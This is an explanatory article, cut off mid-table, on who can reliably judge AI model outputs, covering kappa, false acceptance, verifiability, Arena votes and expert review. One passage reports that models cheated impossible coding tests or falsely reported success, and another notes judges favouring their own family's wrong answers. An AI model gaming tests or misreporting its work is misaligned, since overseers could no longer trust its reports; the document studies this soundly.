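# Who can reliably judge the quality of AI model outputs

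## What it means to judge a model's output reliably

AI models write proofs, programs, reports and stories, and a person, a program or another AI model then has to judge whether the results are good. Developers use these verdicts to train models and combine them into benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test tasks) and public rankings of models. The scores and rankings can be no better than the verdicts, and the quality of the verdicts depends heavily on the task.

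A non-expert might ask a model to prove a theorem, write a function that calculates an order's delivery date, explain why a shop's sales fell in March, or write a short story. A non-expert here is someone who could not have done the task themselves, though they may know a great deal about something else.

This user can tell very little about the proof. They can see that it stays on the subject and ends with the right statement, but they can't tell whether line seven follows from line six. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first grader's maths is wrong, but few can do so for a doctoral student's. The function is easier to judge because the user can run it on a few orders whose delivery dates they already know, though this doesn't show whether it would give the right date for an order placed on 29 February.

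The user may know something about the sales figures that the model doesn't, such as that there were roadworks outside the shop in March, and can reject an explanation that ignores this. But if the model counted the returned orders twice, its explanation will read just as smoothly. Huyen describes the same problem with book summaries, where anyone can reject gibberish but you might have to read the book to check a coherent summary. The user knows at once whether they enjoyed the story, and nobody can correct them on that. Whether an editor would think it was good is a separate question, as is whether the editor's opinion should count for more.

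### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently judges give the same verdict on the same output, whether one judge looks twice or several judges look once. Validity is whether the verdict measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on AI models as judges, links lower reliability to random errors, which make results vary from one try to the next, and lower validity to systematic errors, or biases. Averaging many verdicts reduces random error but not a bias that the judges share.

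Judges can agree and all be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have looked very reliable because most of them would have given the same answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the aether to show that expert judgement can fail across a whole field.

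Model judges can also be consistently wrong. Huyen recounts a 2023 experiment in which researchers added worked examples to the instructions for GPT-4, then a leading model, and raised its consistency as a judge from 65% to 77.5%. The researchers warned that a more consistent judge might just be making the same mistakes more consistently. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a clearer case. The study was meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in a team, but its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error was marked down for mentioning it. Three capable model judges reproduced the failure when scored in the same way. Adding more judges, or better ones, would not have helped, because they would have been asked the same wrong question. The mistake also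 biased the result, because it affected one side of the comparison more than the other.

How would one test a judge for validity? Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose making small edits to an output and watching the verdict. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and there the judge should stay put. Others change the correct verdict, and there the judge should move. This gives two numbers:

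- *S*, the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same
- *R*, the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A thermometer stuck on one reading has a perfect *S* and an *R* of zero. Chen and colleagues prove that neither *S* nor *R* limits the other, so years of work on making judges steadier could in principle have left them no more sensitive.

They then measured both on seven model judges, using scientific claims, some of which went further than their evidence. One claim held that a method may improve performance in a particular river basin. An edit might extend the claim to all basins, or say that the method improves performance "substantially and consistently" in that one. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of meaningful ones. They were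 better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases than that it now sounded more certain. Overclaiming is a narrow and rather subtle quality, so the 31.9% should not be read as a general figure for model judges, but it does show that judges can score well on consistency and still miss most meaningful changes.

Agreement with human judges is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. On MT-Bench, a well-known set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the votes. A judge could therefore match about two thirds of the votes without understanding the answers.

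### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges who hardly look at the items can still agree often. If two people each pass nearly everything, they will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

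Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge passes an item. If one judge passes a share *a* of the items and the other a share *b*, then pₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail, and agree on 80.

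| | Verdicts split evenly | Both judges pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 80 |
| Both fail | 40 | 0 |
| One passes, the other fails | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the left-hand column, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In the right-hand column, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.02 / 0.18, or about −0.11. The second row shows that the judges in the right-hand column never fail the same output, so their 80% agreement doesn't help if the purpose of judging was to find the bad outputs.

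*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example of this. Two examiners looked at 60 eyes and decided whether each animal was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but 52 of those verdicts were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. In a rearranged version of the data, with the same 88% agreement but the agreed verdicts split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa was 0.77.

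A low kappa does not prove that the judges are bad, though. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes the effect either to an outcome that really is very common or to a judge who leans towards one verdict, and only the second is the judge's fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises looking at each category's contribution separately, because a single total can hide the problem. It is safest to ask for the agreement rate, kappa and the share of passes together, and to ignore the common labels under which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", because the statisticians who proposed them in 1977 supported them only with their own opinion. Kappa also measures only reliability, so two judges with the same bias can score a perfect 1.

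### Passing a wrong answer

When the correct verdict is known, one can score a judge directly. The obvious score is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. For many purposes, the false acceptance rate matters more. This is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the false positive rate.

A judge can be highly accurate and still have a high false acceptance rate, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 95 answers out of 100 right. A judge that passes every answer is 95% accurate, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. A second judge catches four of the five wrong answers but also rejects eight good ones, so it is only 91% accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 20%. The second judge is plainly better, because the 88 answers it passes contain only one error, while the first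 lets through all five and is no more useful than having no judge.

Lu and colleagues measure this as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the model's answers that are correct. In the example, the first judge has a gain of zero and the second has a gain of about 3.9 percentage points. When errors are common, a fairly accurate judge can still pass many wrong answers. If a model is right only 20% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones is 82% accurate, but nearly half of the answers it passes are wrong.

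Accuracy alone can also be misleading, because a judge can be more accurate overall and still be worse at catching certain errors. Lu and colleagues tested models as solvers and judges across nine benchmarks, from sudoku to graduate science questions. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally more accurate judges of them, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from a model of the same family. These were openly available models from 2025, and the exact rates have surely changed since.

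A false acceptance rate measures how often a judge missed the errors in one particular test, and some errors are harder to see than others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch over time, because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they are least likely to catch. The total number of errors could fall while the false acceptance rate on the remainder rose. They also cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, which a reviewer who trusts the model's closing message will accept.

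A judge should therefore be tested on the kind of mistake it will meet in use. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for judges of olympiad-level mathematics, uses only errors that the strongest models made on their own and deliberately excludes errors planted in correct solutions. Planted errors are convenient, but a judge that spots them may still miss the subtle gaps a strong model leaves.

### What "verifiable" and "subjective" run together

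A task is verifiable if a procedure that does not depend on anyone's taste can show whether its output is right or wrong. A task is subjective if competent judges can disagree about its output without either being mistaken. Benchmark builders stick to verifiable tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives them the rule of thumb that if two experts read the task and each wrote a program to check answers, any answer that passed one program should pass the other. It tells builders to reject requests such as "make this game more fun".

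The distinction is useful, but it bundles several questions together, and a task can come out differently on each.

One is whether a right answer exists at all. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. Call the prompt *X* and the wanted output *Y*. H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(*X*;*Y*) is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. The ratio R\* = I(*X*;*Y*) / H(*Y*) is the task's reliability ceiling, which no model can exceed, however large. Whatever is missing from 1 splits into two parts: a resolvable gap, which more information would close, and a subjective gap, which nothing would. That yields three classes of task:

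- Fully verifiable tasks have neither gap. Formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified code belong here.
- "Ideally verifiable" tasks have only the resolvable gap, like a medical diagnosis that awaits another test or a program whose brief was vague.
- Unverifiable tasks have a subjective gap, and creative writing is the standard example.

A right answer can take many forms. Thousands of different programs can meet one specification, and Majumdar counts them as the same answer if they do the same job. The scheme is about what models can achieve, but it also applies to judges, who are no more able than the model to determine the right answer when the deciding fact is missing. As evidence, Majumdar notes that the best scores on saturated mathematics benchmarks are nearly perfect, while those on most writing benchmarks have stalled well short of the maximum. This fits the theory, but scores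 would also stall if the judges of writing were inconsistent, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Even where a right answer exists, there may be no procedure for finding it. For example, a shop's sales fell in March for some reason, but its records may not contain that reason. People also sometimes judge very well without a procedure they could write down. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy" and point out that some of these are easy to judge. For instance, people can easily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong. So the absence of an automatic check, meaning a program that settles whether an output passes, is a poor guide to whether people can judge that output reliably.

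Checking an output can also take a lot of work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that has extracted one number from a badly formatted table in each of a million PDF files. Every file has a right answer, and anyone can check it by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number, but that is the work the model was supposed to save. The amount of work can also vary within a single task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of models that give way when users insist on a wrong answer, measures it claim by claim. For a logic puzzle, it counts the fewest clues needed to refute an answer, so two wrong answers to the same puzzle can take very different amounts of work to refute. A wrong solution to a set of linear equations can be refuted by substituting it into one equation it doesn't satisfy, but confirming a correct solution means checking every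 equation. A judge who wants to approve good work with confidence usually has to do more checking than one who only needs to show that an answer is wrong.

The knowledge needed to check an output is separate from the cost of checking it. Checking the million PDF files takes patience but no expertise. A specialist might check one step of an advanced proof in a minute, while someone without the training could spend a month on it without success. Paying a non-expert to work longer does not give them the expertise they lack.

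The last question is how much of an output's quality the check covers. Researchers call tasks that can be only partly checked "semi-verifiable". Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, place these tasks between those with an easy, exact check and fully open-ended writing. They stress that the classification depends on the available evaluation procedure rather than the subject. Mathematics has semi-verifiable tasks too. For example, one reference answer in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is the whole statement ∀x ∈ ℝ, x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0. A model could write this correctly in many other ways, and an automatic check that compares expressions will often be too strict and reject them.

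More often, the request contains several requirements and the answer meets only some of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks such requests into a checklist and has a model mark each item. Averaging over the items reduces the effect of the model's random errors, but partial credit can also reward an answer that leaves something out. For example, a delivery-date function that meets nine of ten requirements would score nine out of ten even if the mistake sent every order to the wrong country.

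### Kinds of hard-to-verify task

People who discuss AI safety on internet forums often divide tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify. The hard-to-verify group covers problems that have little in common and need different solutions.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons why a task may be hard to evaluate. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. A better brief can fix an unclear goal. When the goal is clear, the difficulty can have several causes. Some outputs are expensive to check, which a bigger budget solves. Others are hard to check now but will be easy later, such as a forecast of next quarter's sales. Reviewers can also examine some outputs at length and still get them wrong in a predictable direction, in which case extra time and money may only make them more confident. Matters of taste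 differ from all of these because they have no right answer to find. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests that existing tests of AI contain too few hard-to-evaluate tasks compared with the long software projects people do at work. If so, the tests mainly measure performance on the part of the work that is easiest to judge.

Another forum essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, ranks research by how hard it is to evaluate. (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.) "Number-go-up" tasks, where success shows as a rising score, are the easiest. Normal science is harder, though the essay considers humanity's record of evaluating it good. Conceptual research is the hardest because the available check is people thinking about it, which the essay considers rather weak. The ranking fits other fields fairly well. Making a program run faster is a number-go-up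 task, explaining a fall in sales is normal science on a small scale, and deciding what a shop should measure is closer to conceptual research.

### Is checking easier than doing?

One hopeful argument for non-experts is that checking is often easier than doing. The AI researcher Jason Wei made a widely known version of this argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei draws a "verifier's law" from this: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

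Wei does not say that checking is always easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. The same is true of some data-processing programs, since following another person's code can take as long as writing your own. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test. *LLM's Verification Problem* adds translation, arguing that you have to translate a paragraph yourself to be sure of someone else's version. That seems too strong, since a bilingual reader can spot a glaring error at a glance, but it is about right for subtle errors.

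Wei observes that doing some work in advance can make checking easier. In several of Wei's examples, checking is easier for a non-expert only because someone has already done that work. Anybody can mark a competition maths problem with the answer key, or check a program with a good set of tests, but somebody who understood the problem had to write the key or the tests. Expertise is still needed, but only once, at an earlier stage.

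The website example is different because the layperson has no answer key. They can see that the pages load and the photographs appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will collapse under ten million visitors, so they have checked only part of its quality. People can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. It is much harder to confirm that an output has no flaws, which is what passing it implies. A non-expert with help from a good critic is therefore in a far better position than a non-expert alone.

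The sudoku case holds for nearly everyone because the rules are few and simple to apply. Questions of plain fact can't be checked this way. Someone who has forgotten the boiling point of ethanol can't tell whether a proposed figure is right without looking it up. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with AI models. Filtering answers through a judge helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, and models tended to judge well on the tasks they also solved well.

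This affects whether a second AI model can reliably check the first. *LLM's Verification Problem* calls the arrangement circular when checking is almost as hard as solving, because if the first model can't be trusted to solve the problem, there is little reason to trust the second to check the solution. Lu and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that models gained more from a judge in a different model family than from checking their own work, which suggests that a judge can be useful without being more capable, as long as it makes different mistakes.

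### The four requests again

With the questions separated, the four requests no longer line up neatly from verifiable to subjective.

| Request | Is there a right answer? | How one can check | What the check demands | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Yes | A specialist reads every step, or a proof checker runs on a formal version | Deep knowledge to read; little to run the checker | Whether the formal statement means what the theorem meant |
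| Write a function | Yes, once the specification is complete | Run unit tests, read the code | Skill to write good tests; almost none to run them | Cases no test covers, security, ease of maintenance |
| Explain a fall in sales | Usually, though the data may not reveal it | Redo the calculation, look for rival explanations, wait for later figures | Often as much work as the analysis itself, plus knowledge of the shop | Faulty data and causes nobody recorded |
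| Write a short story | No single one | Read it; a program can count the words | A few minutes and one's own taste | Nearly everything, if only the word count is checked |

Of the four, the proof has the most definite right answer, but it is also the one an unaided non-expert can say least about. Any reader can say something true about the story, although it has no single right answer. The sales explanation is perhaps the most awkward to judge. It looks like the function because it has numbers and code that runs, but there is no test for the part that matters most, the step from the numbers to the cause.

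Some people think ordinary users should judge model outputs, since the outputs are for them and very large numbers of them can vote between pairs of answers. Others think domain experts, people trained or practised in the field, should judge because they catch errors that everybody else misses when an answer is fluent. Still others think AI models should judge because they are fast and cheap, can work from a written list of criteria, and may draw on more knowledge of the subject than most available human judges.

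## The case for ordinary users as judges

The best reason to let ordinary users judge is that they know things about their own situation that even an expert outside judge doesn't, and these often determine whether an answer is good. Someone who asks a model for a packing list, for example, knows how long the trip is, what they already own and whether they would read a list of sixty items. Users also bring real requests, whereas people who build tests have to guess what users will want. And with so many users voting, the other votes can outweigh a careless one.

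The usual alternative to users' judgments is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that such questions are rarely open-ended, that they can leak into the data used to train models, and that many complex tasks have no definitive answer. Their website, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. When they sorted users' requests by subject, they found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the total. A panel of experts would struggle to think up such varied requests, let alone judge all the responses. In its *FAQ*, Arena argues that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

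### How Arena collects a vote

A vote on Arena goes like this:

1. The user types any request they like.
2. The site picks two models, sends the request to both and shows the answers side by side without the models' names.
3. The user votes for the better answer. In the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, they can also call it a tie or say that both are bad, and anyone who can't decide can keep chatting with the pair first.
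4. The site reveals the names. Only votes cast before this point count towards the ranking.
5. The site draws a new pair of models for the next request.

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a company they like. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which a model's name appeared. They asked people to compare answers rather than score them because they couldn't get so many people to score by the same standard.

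The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model gets a score, and the chance that a user prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. If one model's score is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. The published scores are those that best fit all the votes. The formula doesn't include whether an answer was true, so truth affects the ranking only if the voters notice it.

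### How often users agree with experts

To find out how good the votes were, Chiang and colleagues randomly chose 160 battles that matched GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, against the weaker Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as the experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

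The table gives the agreement rates, with the agreement expected by chance in brackets. The chance rates are based on how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo, ignoring ties.

| Judges compared | Battles against Llama-2-13B | Battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

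Users agreed with experts about 73% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other about 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to requests that had no right answer, and most of the remaining gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts were students judging questions on every subject, so their advantage probably came more from looking things up than from special knowledge.

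The figures in brackets weaken Chiang and colleagues' conclusion that the votes are of decent quality. GPT-4 Turbo won most of its battles, so chance could explain much of the agreement. On the Llama battles, users agreed with the first expert slightly less often than they would by chance. The experts' agreement with each other on the GPT-3.5 battles was little better. The study is therefore weak evidence that anyone, user or expert, can reliably judge a single pair of answers.

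Users' votes are more reliable in total than individually. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of battles, and the experts in 83% and 89%. The users' mistakes made the models look closer than they were, but did not change the winner in either comparison.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for answers to questions about images. Three doctoral students also judged 100 of the battles. Excluding ties, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%. A ranking of the models based only on 516 expert verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with the users' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

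These results apply to people judging answers to their own questions, and may not carry over to people paid to judge answers to someone else's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalyzes SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts and paid crowdworkers rated separately. The two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. The experts' ratings differed between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized. This may be partly because the crowdworkers had not asked for the summaries and had no use for them.

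### The argument from numbers

The classic explanation of how a ranking can be accurate despite many individual mistakes is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right (competence) and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely (independence). If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a huge group is almost certain to be.

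Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, at least 51 must be right. If *p* is each voter's chance of being right, the majority's chance is

P = Σ C(101, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. For *p* = 0.6 this comes to about 98%, so a crowd of mediocre judges makes an excellent one. For *p* = 0.45 it comes to about 16%, and adding more voters makes it worse.

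The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and many requests on Arena don't have one. A vote between two birthday poems can still measure which one most people prefer, but the theorem gives no reason to think the majority is right.

How well ordinary users judge AI answers depends on the question. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and only 67% of the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so these figures don't show how people normally perform. But when the AI was wrong, only 22% of the participants' own answers were right, and on questions like these a larger crowd would be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

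Independence is the hardest premise to defend. Arena's voters don't decide together, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each voter is right 75% of the time on 70% of questions, but only 25% of the time on the other 30%, where a plausible error misleads most people. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98% of the time. Here the majority is right on almost all of the first group of questions and almost none of the second, or about 70% overall, whether there are 101 voters or a million.

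Votes are arguably independent once the question is fixed, because everybody reads the answers separately. But the competence premise then fails on misleading questions, where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that there is a fundamental tension of this kind between independence and competence.

Some evidence suggests that crowds err in the same direction. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings of empathy than experts did on 18 of 21 aspects. If the experts were right, the crowdworkers shared a bias that averaging can't remove.

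Arena also differs from a jury because each user judges answers to their own request, instead of everyone voting on the same pair. Many votes therefore help settle which model people prefer overall, but the verdict on any one answer is still one person's opinion. Errors that users share affect the ranking only if they favour one model over another, such as a bias towards its writing style.

### What people go by when they can't check

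The main objection to using ordinary users as judges is that people who can't tell whether an answer is right still have to vote, so they may go by its length, formatting, confidence or fluency. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. The two answers were long and detailed, and broadly agreed but stressed different points, and Goedecke had no idea which was better. Goedecke thinks voters in this position reward long, chatty answers full of emojis, and points out that Meta once entered a version of its Llama 4 model that wrote like this. That version came second, while the one Meta released came 32nd.

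The same pattern appears on a larger scale in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. Even after adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other features of its style, the study found that answers with more bold text won more often, as did longer answers and those with a more varied vocabulary. The effects were modest. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even match into a 53–47 one. Such data can't show whether bold text itself wins votes or better answers tend to use more of it.

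Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people AI answers to general-knowledge and exam questions and asked how likely each was to be right. They kept the answers the same but varied the length of the explanation and whether the model claimed to be sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Longer explanations and more certain wording both made people more confident in the answer. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people's ratings favoured the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. People did get better at telling the answers apart when the model's wording matched its real chance of being right, so confident wording is a bad cue only if the model uses it regardless of that chance.

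A newer experiment, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), tested explanations that argue for the answer. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones, which is close to guessing. With an explanation arguing for each answer, those rates rose to 75% and about 58%.

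Palod and colleagues conclude that these explanations persuade without informing. That seems a little strong, because most of the increase in acceptance was for right answers, and with 25 people in each group, the five-point increase for wrong answers could be chance. Still, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without these explanations. That rate fell to about 47% only when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer.

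Stylistic features don't always mislead people, though. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or flattery, and asked three people to judge each pair. On average, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature. This may be because padding is easy to spot next to the same answer without it. Arena's voters usually compare answers with different content, where a longer answer might be padded or more complete, and telling which takes some knowledge of the subject.

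### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether users learn from experience which models to trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

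The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Some learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
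| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Even so, almost half of those without feedback gave up their correct answer to an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. People who got feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser. They trusted it at first and lost trust as they saw its errors, so people without feedback had little reason to change.

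The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and all participants got feedback. Across the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI already led in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

Unlike ordinary assistants, these advisers were told to mislead, and most participants were psychology students answering questions chosen to be hard. The results don't show how often people are misled in daily life. But the lack of feedback is realistic. After a vote, Arena shows which model wrote each answer but not whether either was right, so a user could vote for years without finding out that they keep choosing the wrong answer on some subject.

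### When satisfaction is the point

This objection matters only when the output contains something to check. If someone wants a birthday message for a colleague, ideas for dinner or a less irritable version of an email, the judge is supposed to measure that person's satisfaction. Asking the user is then the most valid method available, and disagreement between users shows how their preferences differ.

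Even a preference for longer or formatted answers may be reasonable. Zilinskas and colleagues say that bold text might sway voters regardless of content or might be part of a clearer answer, and that they can't tell which from their data. Of the request types Chou and colleagues studied, length influenced votes most for image captions and creative writing, and much less for homework and coding. Someone who asks for a description of a picture may want more detail, but a longer solution doesn't help a student if the answer is wrong.

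Many everyday requests produce answers that users can judge only partly by reading them. A user can tell whether a recipe appeals to them and uses what is in the fridge, but not whether the cake will rise. Goedecke makes a similar distinction between judging isolated answers and using a model to get work done. Someone debugging a program soon finds out which model helps, even if the other model's answers were more appealing. This user needs no more expertise than an Arena voter, but does need to try the answer before judging it.

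## The case for domain experts as judges

Trying an answer out doesn't always reveal a mistake in time. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may only find out that they aren't by falling ill, whereas a pharmacist could have spotted the mistake by reading the answer. The argument for relying on such people has four premises:

1. To give a sound verdict on an output, a judge has to notice the errors in it.
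2. Noticing them takes knowledge of the field.
3. Domain experts have that knowledge.
4. Experts agree with one another often enough that the verdict doesn't depend much on which of them gives it.

The argument doesn't apply to a birthday message, which may contain no errors to notice. Almost everyone would agree that errors matter in a diagnosis, a contract or a tax return, so for these the argument depends on its other three premises.

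### Do non-experts miss the errors?

Surge AI, a company that sells expert evaluation of AI models, analysed 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. In another, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI concludes that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and then reward length, formatting and emojis.

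The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it used its own verdicts as the standard. It doesn't say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If it left ties out, 52% is about the level of disagreement expected by chance. If it included them, 52% is not far from the 44% disagreement between users and doctoral students in the VisionArena study.

A patient voter could have caught both mistakes, so the examples don't show that the voters lacked expertise. Anyone can use school geometry to work out that the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The audit is therefore better evidence for careful judging than for hiring experts.

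*Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a study in which therapists and lay people rated the same "reflections", texts that put what a patient has said into other words, as a therapist would. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, an early language model, but only 0.44 for those by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter attributes the drop to better models making subtler mistakes, which lay people miss. Part of the drop could also be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when all the texts are of similar quality. But if Reiter is right, the gap between therapists and lay people has probably widened, because today's models write far better than GPT-3.

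Not every technical subject needs an expert judge. Reiter recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave fairly similar results.

### What experts look for

Part of noticing an error is knowing what to check. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for judging AI answers in their fields. People who had used a dietitian or a tutor did the same, as did an AI model. Everyone wrote criteria after reading the request, then revised them after seeing three answers. These are typical results:

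| | Choosing a healthier cereal | Helping with algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians and teachers | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Explain why one adds the two speeds together |
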